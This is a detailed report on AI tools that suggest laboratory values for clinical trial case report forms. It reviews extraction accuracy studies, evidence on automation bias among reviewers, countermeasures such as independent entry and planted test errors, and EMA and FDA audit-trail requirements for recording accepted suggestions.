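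This division of labour would be risky for laboratory values, even if it is right for ultrasound reports. A model that gets 92.7% of numbers right makes about seven errors in every hundred, more than twice the rate of the Memorial Sloan Kettering data managers. Rules can catch a badly split measurement, but not a haemoglobin value from last month entered in this month's field. The good result for dates is also uncertain, because it rests on 98 values from one clinic, while Wang and colleagues' software did badly on dates and the cancer study described earlier found exact-date accuracy as low as 40% for some fields.

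In these studies, whether people or models were more accurate depended on the task and the model. People were less accurate than models when they had to search long notes for many details, but more accurate than small models when a finding needed interpretation. Neither has been shown to be more accurate at copying a clearly printed number.

### Laboratory tables, photographs and scans

*MedRepBench* (Shang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test on actual laboratory reports. It contains 1,925 images of Chinese medical reports from many institutions, including photographs, screenshots and electronic documents. For the laboratory reports, each model had to list every test's name, value, unit and reference range, and indicate whether the result was abnormal.

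The models recovered between 55.7% and 76.3% of values from the image alone. Every model improved when it also received text from optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns a picture of text into characters, and the range rose to between 70.1% and 87.4%.

The 76.3% figure understates how often the model read numbers correctly. Shang and colleagues counted a value only if the model had also given the test's name in the expected form, so a missing row or an unusual abbreviation made the value count as an error too. The same model recovered 90.1% of the names, so about 15% of the correctly named rows had a wrong or missing value. For the best model with OCR, the share was about 10%. These are the rows that matter for confirmation, because the label looks right and only the number is wrong.

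Current commercial tools may do better. The test excluded GPT, Gemini and Claude, and its open models date from 2025 or earlier. OCR software and a language model also drafted the reference answers. People who audited 200 of the reports agreed with over 97% of the fields and corrected the errors they found, but some errors probably remain in the other reports. However, the researchers had removed blurred, cropped and low-resolution images, which a trial site can't always do with faxed reports.

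Clean electronic documents give much better results. *Can large language models unlock discrete data in ophthalmic diagnostic reports?* (2026) tested a large language model on 20 PDF reports from eye-testing machines, which, like laboratory reports, have printed numbers in a fixed layout. With ordinary instructions, the model extracted every value correctly, but about 10% of the output for one type of report was in the wrong format. With a strict template, the format was always right, but accuracy on values fell to between 97% and 98% for two of the four report types. Extraction took about 5 seconds per report, compared with 57 by hand. Twenty reports in four layouts are too few to show how the model would perform on reports from hundreds of laboratories.

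Software can misread characters in scanned documents. *A software pipeline for medical information extraction with large language models* describes a poor scan of a cancer report in which OCR software read "I/IV" as "1/9", and the language model copied the error. Handwriting is even harder to read. *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports 88% accuracy on scanned memory and thinking tests, with people reviewing only the pages on which two models disagreed.

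The main result of *Analysis of Blood Report Images Using General Purpose Vision-Language Models* (2025) is a similarity score of 0.803 between different models' answers. This doesn't show how accurate the answers were, because the models could score highly while making the same mistakes.

A widely publicised trial experiment adds little evidence on accuracy so far. i-Cubed, an innovation centre at the Duke Clinical Research Institute, had AI systems carry out the steps of a trial, from drafting documents to writing the final report. The institute announced it as a success in February in *i-Cubed Demonstrates AI-Driven Clinical Trial Automation in Major Proof-of-Concept Study* (2026). In Clinical Leader's *i-Cubed Used End-To-End AI In A Proof-Of-Concept Trial* (2026), i-Cubed's associate director, Christoph Hornik, describes "near-perfect accuracy" in transferring participant data to the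 EDC system, but gives no count of values or errors, so nobody can compare the result with a coordinator's work. The health records were synthetic, and none of the systems could identify the eligible patients without help.

### From narrative reports to laboratory values

Most comparisons between people and language models use narrative reports, and their percentages don't apply to laboratory values because the tasks differ. A tool reading a narrative report has to recognize that "no evidence of a nodule" means there isn't one, while the meaning of 12.6 in a laboratory table depends on its row and column. A model that often misreads negation may still read tables well, and one that reads prose well may confuse a current result with a previous one.

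The scoring also differs. Li and colleagues counted a field as correct when the model and the reference both recorded that the report didn't mention it. On a form with 185 fields, many of the correct answers can be easy ones of this kind. A laboratory form has fewer of them because most of its fields are for results that exist.

Human accuracy should be higher on laboratory reports than on notes, because a printed result nearly always has one right answer and needs no clinical judgement to copy. But an error in a number is also harder to notice. *Structured Transformation of Unstructured Prostate MRI Reports Using Large Language Models* found nearly perfect extraction of some numbers, but some models inferred the prostate's dimensions. A reader could tell an inferred laboratory value from a measured one only by searching the report for it.

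The reference answers used to test a tool can also be wrong. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a model's entries from radiotherapy notes matched the routine data 83.8% of the time, but a manual review found that about 7.5% of the routine data were wrong. Some of the apparent tool errors were therefore human errors. The same could happen if a sponsor tested a laboratory tool against old eCRF entries that a coordinator had typed only once.

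The best model's accuracy on the ultrasound reports varied widely, and fell below 65% on a few, partly because unusual formatting caused one error after another. This finding probably applies to laboratory reports too, where an unfamiliar layout could cause similar errors in a tool that performs well on average. Trials collect documents from many institutions. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract Prognostic Pathology Features in Ewing Sarcoma*, for example, used scanned reports of varying clarity, in two languages, from hundreds of North American hospitals.

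A sponsor therefore needs error rates for its own laboratories' reports, measured against reference answers from two people who haven't seen the tool's output. About 300 values without an error would suggest a rate below 1%, provided the values came from many reports. A laboratory that contributes only one participant may never supply 300 values, and its layout may be new to the tool.

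## How over-trust lets wrong values through

The number of wrong values that enter a trial record depends on how often the tool is wrong and how many of its errors the coordinator misses. In the experiment closest to laboratory confirmation, people missed nearly a quarter of the numbers that came from the wrong cell of a table. In the best trials with medical professionals, which are about diagnosis, wrong advice clearly lowered doctors' scores, but checking a diagnosis is very different from checking a number on a page.

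### Two trials with doctors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors had access to the original recommendations, and the other half had access to a set in which the researchers had put errors into three of the six. Three doctors graded the answers without knowing who was in which group.

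The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

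The 14-point difference between the groups is an average over all six cases, although only three had wrong advice. If the errors didn't affect the other three, the difference on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The comparison group received good advice rather than none, so the difference combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. A doctor who ignored ChatGPT might also have scored lower than one who followed its correct recommendations. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects.

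Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who worked on the *Trust or Verify?* trial, has since tested a remedy. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from June, reports the results. This time, 72 doctors trained to use AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and every doctor was given three recommendations that contained serious errors. One group also received a nudge, a prompt meant to influence their choices without restricting them.

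The nudge showed doctors how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, which was meant to give them realistic expectations, and gave them a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic-light-style signal (red, amber or green) for each case. The rating and signal were both based on the average of three language models from different families. Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The nudge probably helped, but the true benefit could be very small, and the trial can't show which part of the nudge was responsible.

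It also isn't clear whether the nudge made doctors reject correct advice. According to the registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the main question was whether the nudge would reduce acceptance of incorrect recommendations, but the reported result is a single score across all six cases. If the nudge raised scores by 20 points on cases with wrong advice and lowered them by 5 on cases with correct advice, the average gain would be 7.5 points, almost exactly what the trial found. With a tool that is wrong once in a hundred cases, the same nudge would lower the average score by nearly 5 points.

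### Why diagnosis is an imperfect guide

A coordinator who doubts a suggested haemoglobin of 12.6 can look at the laboratory report and see that the value is 9.8, whereas a doctor who doubts a suggested diagnosis has to reason through the case again and may still get it wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. This suggests that people would be better at catching a wrong laboratory value than a wrong diagnosis, if they check the report.

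Experienced staff may also do better than the participants in many experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, who had no stake in the work or knowledge of it. Evidence of automation bias was much weaker when experts did something close to their real work, as they did in all four studies that didn't find it. An experienced coordinator checking a familiar laboratory's reports is more like these experts than the marketplace workers, although the doctors in Pakistan were experts too.

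But laboratory values are repetitive, and wrong suggestions are rare. The doctors had more than 12 minutes per case, and half of the recommendations in the flawed group were wrong, whereas a coordinator may spend a few seconds on each value and see one error in a hundred. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that people monitor highly reliable systems poorly and that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI seldom makes mistakes. A better tool could therefore leave a larger share of its errors undetected, even if it leaves fewer errors overall.

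Some of these differences would make the drop larger in laboratory confirmation and others would make it smaller, so the 14-point figure isn't a reliable estimate for that task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. As in the trials, professional knowledge and training in AI don't make people who confirm laboratory values immune to this bias.

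### Experiments with planted errors

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a task much closer to a coordinator's work. They asked 2,784 people, recruited online in the United States, to check numbers against tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. Each screen showed a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI" (a scope is a category of emissions). The participant marked the number as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

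Everyone saw the same ten tables. The results below come from the last seven, four of which had a wrong suggestion. The laboratory examples are analogies.

| Planted error | Share caught | Similar laboratory error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% | 1.4 becomes 1.1 |
| Real value from another year or scope | About 77% | The previous haemoglobin result |
| Value that breaks one of the task's rules | 31% | A potassium result that the laboratory has replaced |

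The participants did badly on the last type even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. They had to understand which value counted, not just compare digits. A coordinator has to do the same when a file contains both a preliminary and a corrected report.

The participants had little experience of emissions tables, so a coordinator might do better on laboratory reports. But the participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each of these seven tables, with only one number to check, and errors were still common. Beck and colleagues had no group that read the tables without suggestions. Some people would have misread the tables anyway, so trust in the AI doesn't explain all the missed errors.

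In the Shanghai experiment with prefilled trial forms, people let through an estimated 45% of the typed values that the software got wrong. Beck's participants missed 18% to 23% of wrong values when no special knowledge was needed. Together, these results suggest that reviewers catch between half and four-fifths of wrong numbers. The range is rough, but even at its upper end, review is far from reliable. If a tool got 10 of every 1,000 values wrong, two to five of those errors would remain after review.

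Checking by eye was a weak way to catch data-entry errors long before AI tools existed. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 students to type 30 data sheets once, type them and check the entries by eye, or type them twice and compare the two versions. Visual checking left about 30 times as many errors as double entry and wasn't significantly better than typing once with no check.

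Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, planted errors in 20 data sheets they had already entered and asked 412 students to find and correct them. The students checked the data by eye, read it aloud alone, read it aloud with a partner, or entered it a second time (double entry). Double entry was again clearly the most accurate. Reading aloud alone was faster than double entry but less accurate, and it did better than visual checking for one type of data.

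No AI was involved in either experiment, so over-trust in AI can't explain why the students missed so much. Comparing two sets of numbers seems to be difficult in itself. This strengthens the case for independent entry, at least for critical values. The benefit to a trial's overall result may be small, however. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* covers four trials of the worm treatment albendazole and found that double entry reduced errors but had a limited effect on the calculated infection rates and on how the researchers classified the drug's efficacy.

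### Accepting a page or a plausible number

A button that accepts a whole page lets a coordinator approve forty values with one decision. The coordinator may check the first few values, find them correct, and assume that the tool read the rest equally well. In the worked report earlier, the creatinine at the top was right, so a coordinator who stopped there would have accepted three wrong values below it. The countermeasure is to require a separate decision for each value. This failure is inferred from how such a button works, since participants in these experiments judged one item at a time.

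Even a coordinator who confirms each value separately can judge whether a number looks reasonable without comparing it with the report. Someone who has seen hundreds of blood counts knows that 12.6 g/dL is an ordinary haemoglobin, and recognising this is quicker than finding the number in the report. The errors that pass most easily are therefore those that make an abnormal result look normal, which is particularly dangerous for safety data.

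In studies, people have missed plausible wrong numbers, but the explanation is partly inferred. Beck's participants caught fewer real values taken from the wrong cell than garbled digits. This would be expected if some of them only checked that the number was in the table, but nobody recorded what they looked at. Reading the lab report before seeing the AI's suggestion is the natural countermeasure, and saying the result aloud with its test name and unit may also help. Barchard's results give some support for reading aloud, though not for every type of data.

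### Missing what the screen leaves out

A box around the source passage draws the coordinator's attention to that passage and away from the rest of the report. If it surrounds only "12.6", the coordinator may confirm the digits without reading the heading "previous result" above them. The general problem appeared in the student experiment with highlighted answers, but its extension to laboratory reports is still an inference. The larger box suggested earlier would reduce the risk, though the coordinator would still need to read outside it.

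Results the tool omits are harder to notice than wrong ones because there is no suggestion to doubt. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that people in aviation and monitoring tasks overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag. Similarly, a coordinator who has checked twenty suggestions may think the lab report is finished and miss a platelet count that the tool omitted from the top of the last page.

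Having a second AI check the values may not solve the problem. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper.

For laboratory reports, the software could count the result rows it recognises and show the coordinator that there are 21 rows but only 20 suggestions. Blank fields are also risky if people take them to mean that there was nothing to find. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that withholding uncertain AI advice from clinicians reduced the harm overall but led to more false negatives, or missed problems. This is another reason to mark blank fields "not found", so that the coordinator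 goes back to the report.

High confidence scores can also discourage checking. A score of 98% looks like the result of a completed check, even when the tool has correctly read a superseded value, as it did with the potassium. Coordinators may therefore treat the score as proof, though this is an inference. The nudge trial suggests that accuracy ratings can influence doctors, but its published result doesn't show what they did when a wrong recommendation had a good rating. A sensible precaution is to show low scores as warnings and hide high ones.

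### Explaining away a mismatch

A coordinator can notice that two values differ and still end up with the wrong one. Barchard and colleagues observed this in students using double entry. Whenever these students made errors, they had made the two sets of entries match, and some introduced new errors in doing so. Their attention had moved from the original sheet to the mismatch on the screen, which they could clear by making the entries agree, even on a wrong value.

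The coordinator can also invent a plausible reason why an AI suggestion is right. Suppose the report shows a bilirubin of 1.4 and the tool suggests 1.2. The coordinator remembers that this laboratory sometimes issues corrected reports, assumes the tool has read a newer one, and accepts 1.2 without looking for it. Barchard and colleagues suggest giving mismatches to a new person who focuses on the original data sheet. For a laboratory value, that person should read the report before seeing the coordinator's reading or the tool's suggestion.

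A wrong suggestion can also reinforce a mistake the coordinator has already made. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of AI advice in pathology, calls this effect "false confirmation". If the coordinator and the tool misread a smudged digit in the same way, the match may remove the coordinator's doubt about it, so an illegible value needs a clean copy even when the two readings agree.

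### Relaxing, and relying on other checkers

After a long run of correct suggestions, checking begins to feel pointless. Some participants who tried the form-filling tool in *OmniFill* (2023) had, by their own account, stopped checking its suggestions manually. In a trial, a coordinator might accept 200 correct values from one laboratory and start to check less carefully. If the laboratory then redesigns its report and puts previous results where the current ones used to be, the coordinator could confirm an old result as the current one. Software that recognises a new layout could require a full check of the first few reports, and planted errors might keep people alert at other times.

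The coordinator and the monitor may also each rely on the other to catch errors. The coordinator accepts a doubtful value because a monitor will see it later, and the monitor samples lightly because the coordinator has confirmed everything. This is an inference, but a related problem appeared in the intensive care study of glucose readings, where nurses who typed from a technician's log copied the technician's errors. Telling each person exactly what the others check can counter this. If the monitoring plan covers bilirubin but not platelets, the coordinator should know that nobody is likely to look at the platelet count again.

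Adding an AI checker can let more wrong values through if people assume that it works. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers put deliberate errors into data that people had extracted from published sources, then asked a language model to check them. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed swapped entries in two columns and swapped rows that matched data to the wrong source. Together these swaps put wrong data into 40 cells, and the model cited page numbers as the source of that data. A coordinator who saw a page reference beside "verified by AI" would have had good reason to accept the value. The swapped columns resemble a laboratory error in which a previous result is entered in place of the current one.

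### Making rejection as easy as acceptance

If the coordinator must accept each value separately, they can't approve a whole page with one click, but they can still click through forty values without reading the report. The experiments don't compare the two designs, so the case for separate acceptance rests mostly on common sense.

Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to type the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. These participants rejected fewer suggestions than the others. They accepted more wrong values but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse. It was 68%, against 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors.

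In trial software, accepting a value usually takes one click, while correcting it means typing a number, perhaps changing the unit, and giving a reason. A tired, unsure coordinator will be tempted to accept. People who clean data may also leave a doubtful value unchanged because they feel a wrong change is more blameworthy than a missed error (*The Human Factor in Data Cleaning*, 2026).

The screen could offer two equally prominent choices, "matches the report" and "does not match", and ask for the correction only afterwards. Choosing a reason from a short menu would take less effort than typing one. Beck and colleagues recommend going further by having one group judge the suggestions and another correct those the first group rejects. That would remove the incentive to accept, but a small site may not have a second person, and the second person would have to reopen the report.

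### Showing the suggestion later

The best-supported countermeasure is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research that found this reduces over-reliance. Committing first makes the coordinator read the lab report, which no warning or confidence score can do. Double entry works partly because it also makes people read the report.

People who have reached a right answer can still change it after seeing wrong advice from an AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, participants made an identification and then received advice from an AI. The study counted switching to follow incorrect advice as automation bias, and reports rates of 3.9% and 9.0% in its two samples. In the harder rounds, part of the picture was hidden, so participants couldn't verify the advice. A coordinator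 with a clear lab report can check the suggested value against it, so switching should be less common.

A timer that shows the suggestion after five seconds is much weaker, because the coordinator can just wait. The earlier idea, showing each suggestion only after the coordinator clicks on its row, would at least make them find the test on the page. It would have helped with the haemoglobin value only if they also had to click on the right column.

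### Planting test errors

A sponsor can measure how well people check by inserting suggestions that it knows to be wrong. If a coordinator catches 40 out of 50, the detection rate is about 80%, but because of chance the true rate could be anywhere from 67% to 89%. At one planted error per hundred values, the coordinator would have to check 5,000 values to encounter all 50 errors. The sponsor could combine results from several coordinators to judge the process, but would learn little about any one coordinator that way.

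The errors used to test reviewers should resemble those the tool makes. A test with only mistyped digits would overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because Beck's participants caught 82% of those but only 31% of the errors that required knowledge of a rule. A useful test would include values taken from previous results or superseded reports, missing signs and omitted rows.

Planted errors must never remain in the trial record. They are safest in a separate practice system, but people may check more carefully there than in their ordinary work. If a sponsor uses them in live work, the software has to stop an accepted error from being saved, show the coordinator the correct value at once, and keep the test separate from the participant's data. Few sponsors would accept even a small chance of a false potassium result reaching a doctor.

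Planted errors are a good way to measure how well people detect mistakes, but they have not yet been shown to improve detection by making people more careful. Beck and colleagues showed some participants three wrong suggestions at the start and others three correct ones, and this made no meaningful difference to how they handled the next seven. The experiment was short, however, and they propose that future studies spread such checks through the task and adapt the task to how people perform.

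### Limiting the workload and training reviewers

AHRQ says that automation bias is particularly likely during long sessions and under time pressure. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, calls the evidence on time limits ambiguous. It also notes that the bias occurs when people have only one task, which suggests that the difficulty of checking may matter as much as the number of distractions.

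Beck's results are mixed too. Time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. After allowing for other differences between people, those who took longer caught more wrong values but also rejected more correct ones. Capping the number of reports in a session would be reasonable, but these studies don't show what the cap should be. A site could set one by comparing how many planted errors its coordinators catch in the first and second half hours of a session.

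The evidence that training reduces over-trust is weaker than its popularity suggests. The doctors in the 2025 trial had 20 hours of AI training and still scored lower when given flawed advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for medical students, with a lecture followed by chatbot practice, and reports that evidence on automation bias at this stage of training is still limited.

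Correcting people's past work may not be enough either. *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact* examined 730,194 entries from a survey of 6,446 people and found that checking and correcting a data manager's entries didn't reduce later mistakes. In Beck's experiment, offering half of the participants the chance of a bonus for being among the most accurate tenth also made no difference.

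Training coordinators to recognize specific errors seems more promising than giving them general warnings about AI. A coordinator who has seen the tool take a value from the previous-result column knows to read the column heading, which a general warning wouldn't teach. The 31% catch rate for rule-based errors also supports this, but none of these studies tested such training on laboratory reports.

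### False alarms and needless corrections

Making people more suspicious can also lead them to reject correct values. In Beck's experiment, participants with negative views of AI were more accurate overall because they missed fewer errors, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. For one table, only 21% of participants recognised that the suggestion was right, because they needed to know two different ways to count emissions from electricity. The converted creatinine in the worked report could cause the same problem. A coordinator who sees 1.10 on the page and 97 on the screen, and doesn't notice the units, may replace a correct value with a wrong one.

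A coordinator who rejects a correct suggestion, then accepts it after rechecking the report, loses a few seconds. Review does harm when the coordinator changes a correct suggestion to a wrong value, which the earlier comparison of full and selective review assumed never happens. Let *f* be the share of correct suggestions changed in this way, and let *e* and *d* again be the tool's error rate and the detection rate. Review reduces the number of errors only if *e*·*d* is greater than (1 − *e*)·*f*.

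With 10 wrong suggestions in 1,000 and a detection rate of 70%, the coordinator removes seven errors. Wrongly changing seven of the 990 correct values would cancel that benefit, so *f* has to stay below about 0.7%. For a tool with one error in 1,000, the limit is about 0.07%. The more accurate the tool, the more it matters that people don't change values without good reason. In the Shanghai experiment, people's changes caused 16 of the 121 remaining errors in typed fields, so the risk is real, though smaller than the risk of accepting wrong values.

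Warnings from software can also become a burden. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes an automatic gate for data extracted from scientific papers, which held back 402 of 816 values. Many were held back because the gate rejected any label it didn't recognise, so real errors were mixed with unusual notation. Others were outside the database's scope. Omitting values may be acceptable in a database that doesn't need them all, but a coordinator can't leave out half of a participant's results.

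If a laboratory tool raised an alarm at every unfamiliar abbreviation, coordinators would soon dismiss even its useful alarms. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an aid. It would be better for the tool to ask once whether "T. Bili" means total bilirubin at this laboratory, have a second person confirm the answer, and ask again only if the laboratory changes its report. Warnings about conflicting results or a missing less-than sign should still appear every time, because the right answer can differ between reports.

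## Where the confirmation is recorded and who answers for it

When a coordinator accepts a suggested value, the trial database stores a number, a name and a time. This record may be exactly the same whether the coordinator compared the value with the laboratory report or never opened the report. Regulators have detailed rules on recording who entered or changed a value, but these cover people who type values and systems that send them automatically, and an AI suggestion that a person accepts has elements of both.

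### What the audit trail has to contain

The audit trail is the automatic, time-stamped record of who entered or changed a value. Under section 6.2.1 of the European Medicines Agency's guideline on computerised systems, it should cover the first entry of every value and each later change. It should show the field, the date and time, the user's name, role and organisation and, where applicable, the reason. For a change, it should also show the old and new values. Changes should be recorded by field, not by page, so a line stating that a coordinator updated the blood chemistry form on 4 March isn't enough.

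The investigator, the sponsor and inspectors should all be able to read the audit trail, including the history of any single value in the live system. The whole trail should also be exportable in a form that helps to find patterns across participants or sites. Ordinary users should not be able to switch the trail off. If an administrator switches it off, the system should log that automatically.

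Under section 6.2.2, each trial needs procedures for a risk-based review of its audit trail, with most attention to critical data. The agency expects this review to continue during the trial unless there is a good reason against it. Reviewers can look for signs of manipulation, values entered at odd hours, and staff who need more training. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Common deviations related to data-handling, etc. in investigator-initiated trials* lists audit trails, their review and the investigator's control over data among the problem areas.

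The American position is similar on what an audit trail must contain but less strict about reviewing it. According to FDA's *Electronic Systems, Electronic Records, and Electronic Signatures in Clinical Investigations* (2024), an audit trail must include the date and time, the person, and the old and new values. Periodic review "may be helpful", and the sponsor should decide on it after assessing the risks. Because the document is guidance, only its "must" statements, which come from regulations, are binding. The FDA intends to use discretion in enforcing some of those.

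Of these texts, the European Medicines Agency's good clinical practice guideline comes closest to calling for a record of the confirmation itself. Its section 4 covers metadata, the information that gives a value its context, such as the unit, the user and the time of entry. For the more critical data, whoever is responsible for a system should make sure that it can "record and maintain workflow actions in addition to direct data entry/changes". The guideline doesn't define "workflow actions", but clicking "matches the report" is one in the ordinary sense of the words. It also lets the responsible party decide which metadata to review and keep, so a sponsor could probably justify keeping less for a chloride result than for a bilirubin result.

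### Whether the trail should include the suggestion

These texts clearly cover the value the coordinator accepts, but none deals with an AI suggestion awaiting confirmation. Applying them to the suggestion requires an inference, and there are arguments for and against it.

The European guideline on computerised systems calls for an audit trail of the creation and modification of all electronic data. Its glossary defines "data" broadly enough to include any form of information, so a displayed suggestion would seem to qualify. Under the FDA's questions and answers, if an edit check prompts a user to correct a submitted value, the trail should include the original response, the fact that the check prompted a correction, and any change. A suggestion also influences what a person enters, so the same reasoning would favour keeping a record of it.

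FDA's *Electronic Source Data in Clinical Investigations* (2013) starts the audit trail when data reach the eCRF. A suggestion that the coordinator rejects never reaches the eCRF, so the trail doesn't record it. The rule on edit checks also applies to values that someone has already submitted. The FDA doesn't expect a trail to record every keystroke, only deliberate actions such as saving or submitting.

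The second argument is probably closer to the wording of the rules, at least in the United States. A sponsor that discards rejected suggestions may not be breaking any explicit rule. Discarding them would still be unwise, because without them nobody can work out how often the tool was wrong or how often reviewers noticed.

### Who counts as the originator

Under the FDA's 2013 guidance, every value in the eCRF has a "data originator", the person or system authorised to enter it. The sponsor keeps a list of all originators. If an authorised person transcribes a value from a laboratory report, that person is the originator and the report is the source. If a system fills in the field automatically, the system is the originator, and the record should identify it by name and type.

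An accepted suggestion comes partly from the software, which supplies the digits, and partly from the coordinator, who decides to use them. It seems better to name the coordinator as the originator, since the field stays empty until the coordinator acts. The record should also name the tool, because otherwise the value will look as if the coordinator typed it. The European guideline supports this, since it calls for data to be attributable to the person "and/or system" that generated them.

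Under selective review, some values enter the record without anyone looking at them. On any natural reading, the tool is then the originator of those values. The FDA's 2024 document treats a wearable sensor the same way when it sends readings without human intervention. A coordinator's name should not appear beside a value the coordinator never saw, even if they uploaded the report. Otherwise a monitor can't tell confirmed values from unread ones, and may skip those that most need checking.

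### A sample record

In the report worked through earlier, the tool suggested a haemoglobin of 12.6 g/dL from the previous-result column, and the coordinator corrected it to 9.8. A full record of that correction, with invented identifiers, could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Participant, visit and field | 014-0037, visit 4, haemoglobin |
| Report and page | LAB-58213, page 2 |
| Passage the tool marked | "12.6", column headed "previous result" |
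| Suggestion | 12.6 g/dL, confidence 97% |
| Tool version | 3.2, with field map 7 |
| Time of display | 4 March 2026, 09:12:31 UTC |
| Accepted value | 9.8 g/dL |
| Reviewer | M. Silva, site coordinator, St Anne's Hospital |
| Time of decision | 4 March 2026, 09:12:58 UTC |
| Action | Corrected |
| Reason | Tool read the previous-result column |

The audit trail rules clearly cover the field, the accepted value, the reviewer and the time of the decision. The other items are included because someone may need them later. The report number and page let a monitor go straight to the source, which matters when a file contains both an original and a corrected report. If a fault is discovered in the tool, the version shows which other values it may have affected. The time of display is needed to work out how long the coordinator took to decide.

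The need to record a reason is less obvious. The rules call for a reason when someone changes a trial value, but 9.8 is the first value entered in this field, so the coordinator has corrected the tool's suggestion rather than the record. An ordinary audit trail would show only that M. Silva entered 9.8, not that the tool had suggested a different value.

If the software wrote its suggestion of 12.6 into the field and the coordinator then changed it, the ordinary audit trail would capture both values and the reason for the change. But the European guideline appears to forbid prefilled fields. In the safer design, the field stays empty until the coordinator acts, so the vendor must make the software save the suggestion separately or no record of it will remain.

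Under the European guideline, the audit trail visible to blinded users must not reveal who is on which treatment. A passage copied from a report could reveal this, for example by showing a drug level. It could also contain the participant's name, so a record that the sponsor can open should use the participant code, and the report itself should stay at the site.

### Three places to keep it

The EDC system's audit trail is the most obvious place to record the confirmation. A monitor can then see the history of the suggestion beside the value without a second login, and the history is archived with the rest of the trial. The investigator also gets a copy, because under the European guideline the site should receive its data with the audit trail before it loses access to the system. However, a trail designed for typed values may have no field for a report page or a tool version. Staff could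 put everything in the reason field, but nobody could then easily sort the records by tool version or count the corrections. The FDA recommends keeping the trail in a form that people can search and sort.

The extraction tool's own log can hold much more, including the marked passage, the confidence score and the time of each click. But it can't replace the EDC trail, because under the European guideline each system should store its audit trail internally. The two need a durable link, such as a record number stored in both systems. A web address may stop working when the vendor reorganises its site. It would also be sensible to store a digital fingerprint of the report, which is a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file is altered. Both systems should identify the coordinator in the same way and use the same time zone, or their entries will be hard to match.

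Keeping the log with the vendor also makes the sponsor depend on the vendor's cooperation. The FDA expects the sponsor to have access to all study records that an IT provider holds, because FDA inspectors may ask for them. When a contract for a hosted system ends, the sponsor should obtain the metadata and still be able to link them to each value. EMA's *Notice to sponsors on validation and qualification of computerised systems* (2026) bars sponsors from using a vendor's systems in trials if the vendor won't let inspectors see documents on how the systems were tested, even if many other sponsors use them. The notice concerns validation documents, not logs of suggestions, but a vendor that withholds those documents may well withhold the logs too.

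The third possibility is a note on the source document. The coordinator could write "Hb 9.8 entered 4 March, M.S." on the report, beside the investigator's own note. The note must not obscure the original result. The site controls the note without depending on any vendor, and a monitor who opens the report will see it. However, each note takes a few seconds to write, has no automatic time stamp, and usually omits the tool's suggestion and version. Handwritten notes are also impractical to search in large numbers.

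Splitting the record between the EDC audit trail and the tool's log seems best. The EDC trail would hold the suggestion, the action, the tool version and a record number, which are the items people are most likely to need. The tool's log would hold the rest, and the sponsor would export it at agreed times during the trial, not just when the contract ends. Handwritten notes are reasonable when a system is down or to explain something unusual, such as a phone call to the laboratory about an illegible digit.

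### What disappears with the suggestion

If the vendor deletes its log and the EDC system never stored the suggestion, the trial loses the history of how its haemoglobin value of 9.8 got into the record. The value itself remains, and anyone with the lab report can check that it is right.

If the trial record keeps only the final value of 9.8, nobody can tell whether the coordinator typed it, accepted it from the tool, or used it to correct a suggested 12.6. The sponsor can't calculate the tool's error rate, the share of suggestions each coordinator accepted, or the share of errors a selective filter caught. With independent entry, nobody can show that the coordinator's reading came before the tool's.

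Finding the effects of a fault also takes much longer without the log. Suppose a vendor discovers after ten months that version 3.2 read the wrong column on one laboratory's reports. The trial has 6,000 laboratory values, and the log shows that 400 of them came from that version and that laboratory. At 20 seconds each, rechecking the 400 would take a little over two hours. Without the log, the sponsor might have to recheck all 6,000, which would take about 33 hours.

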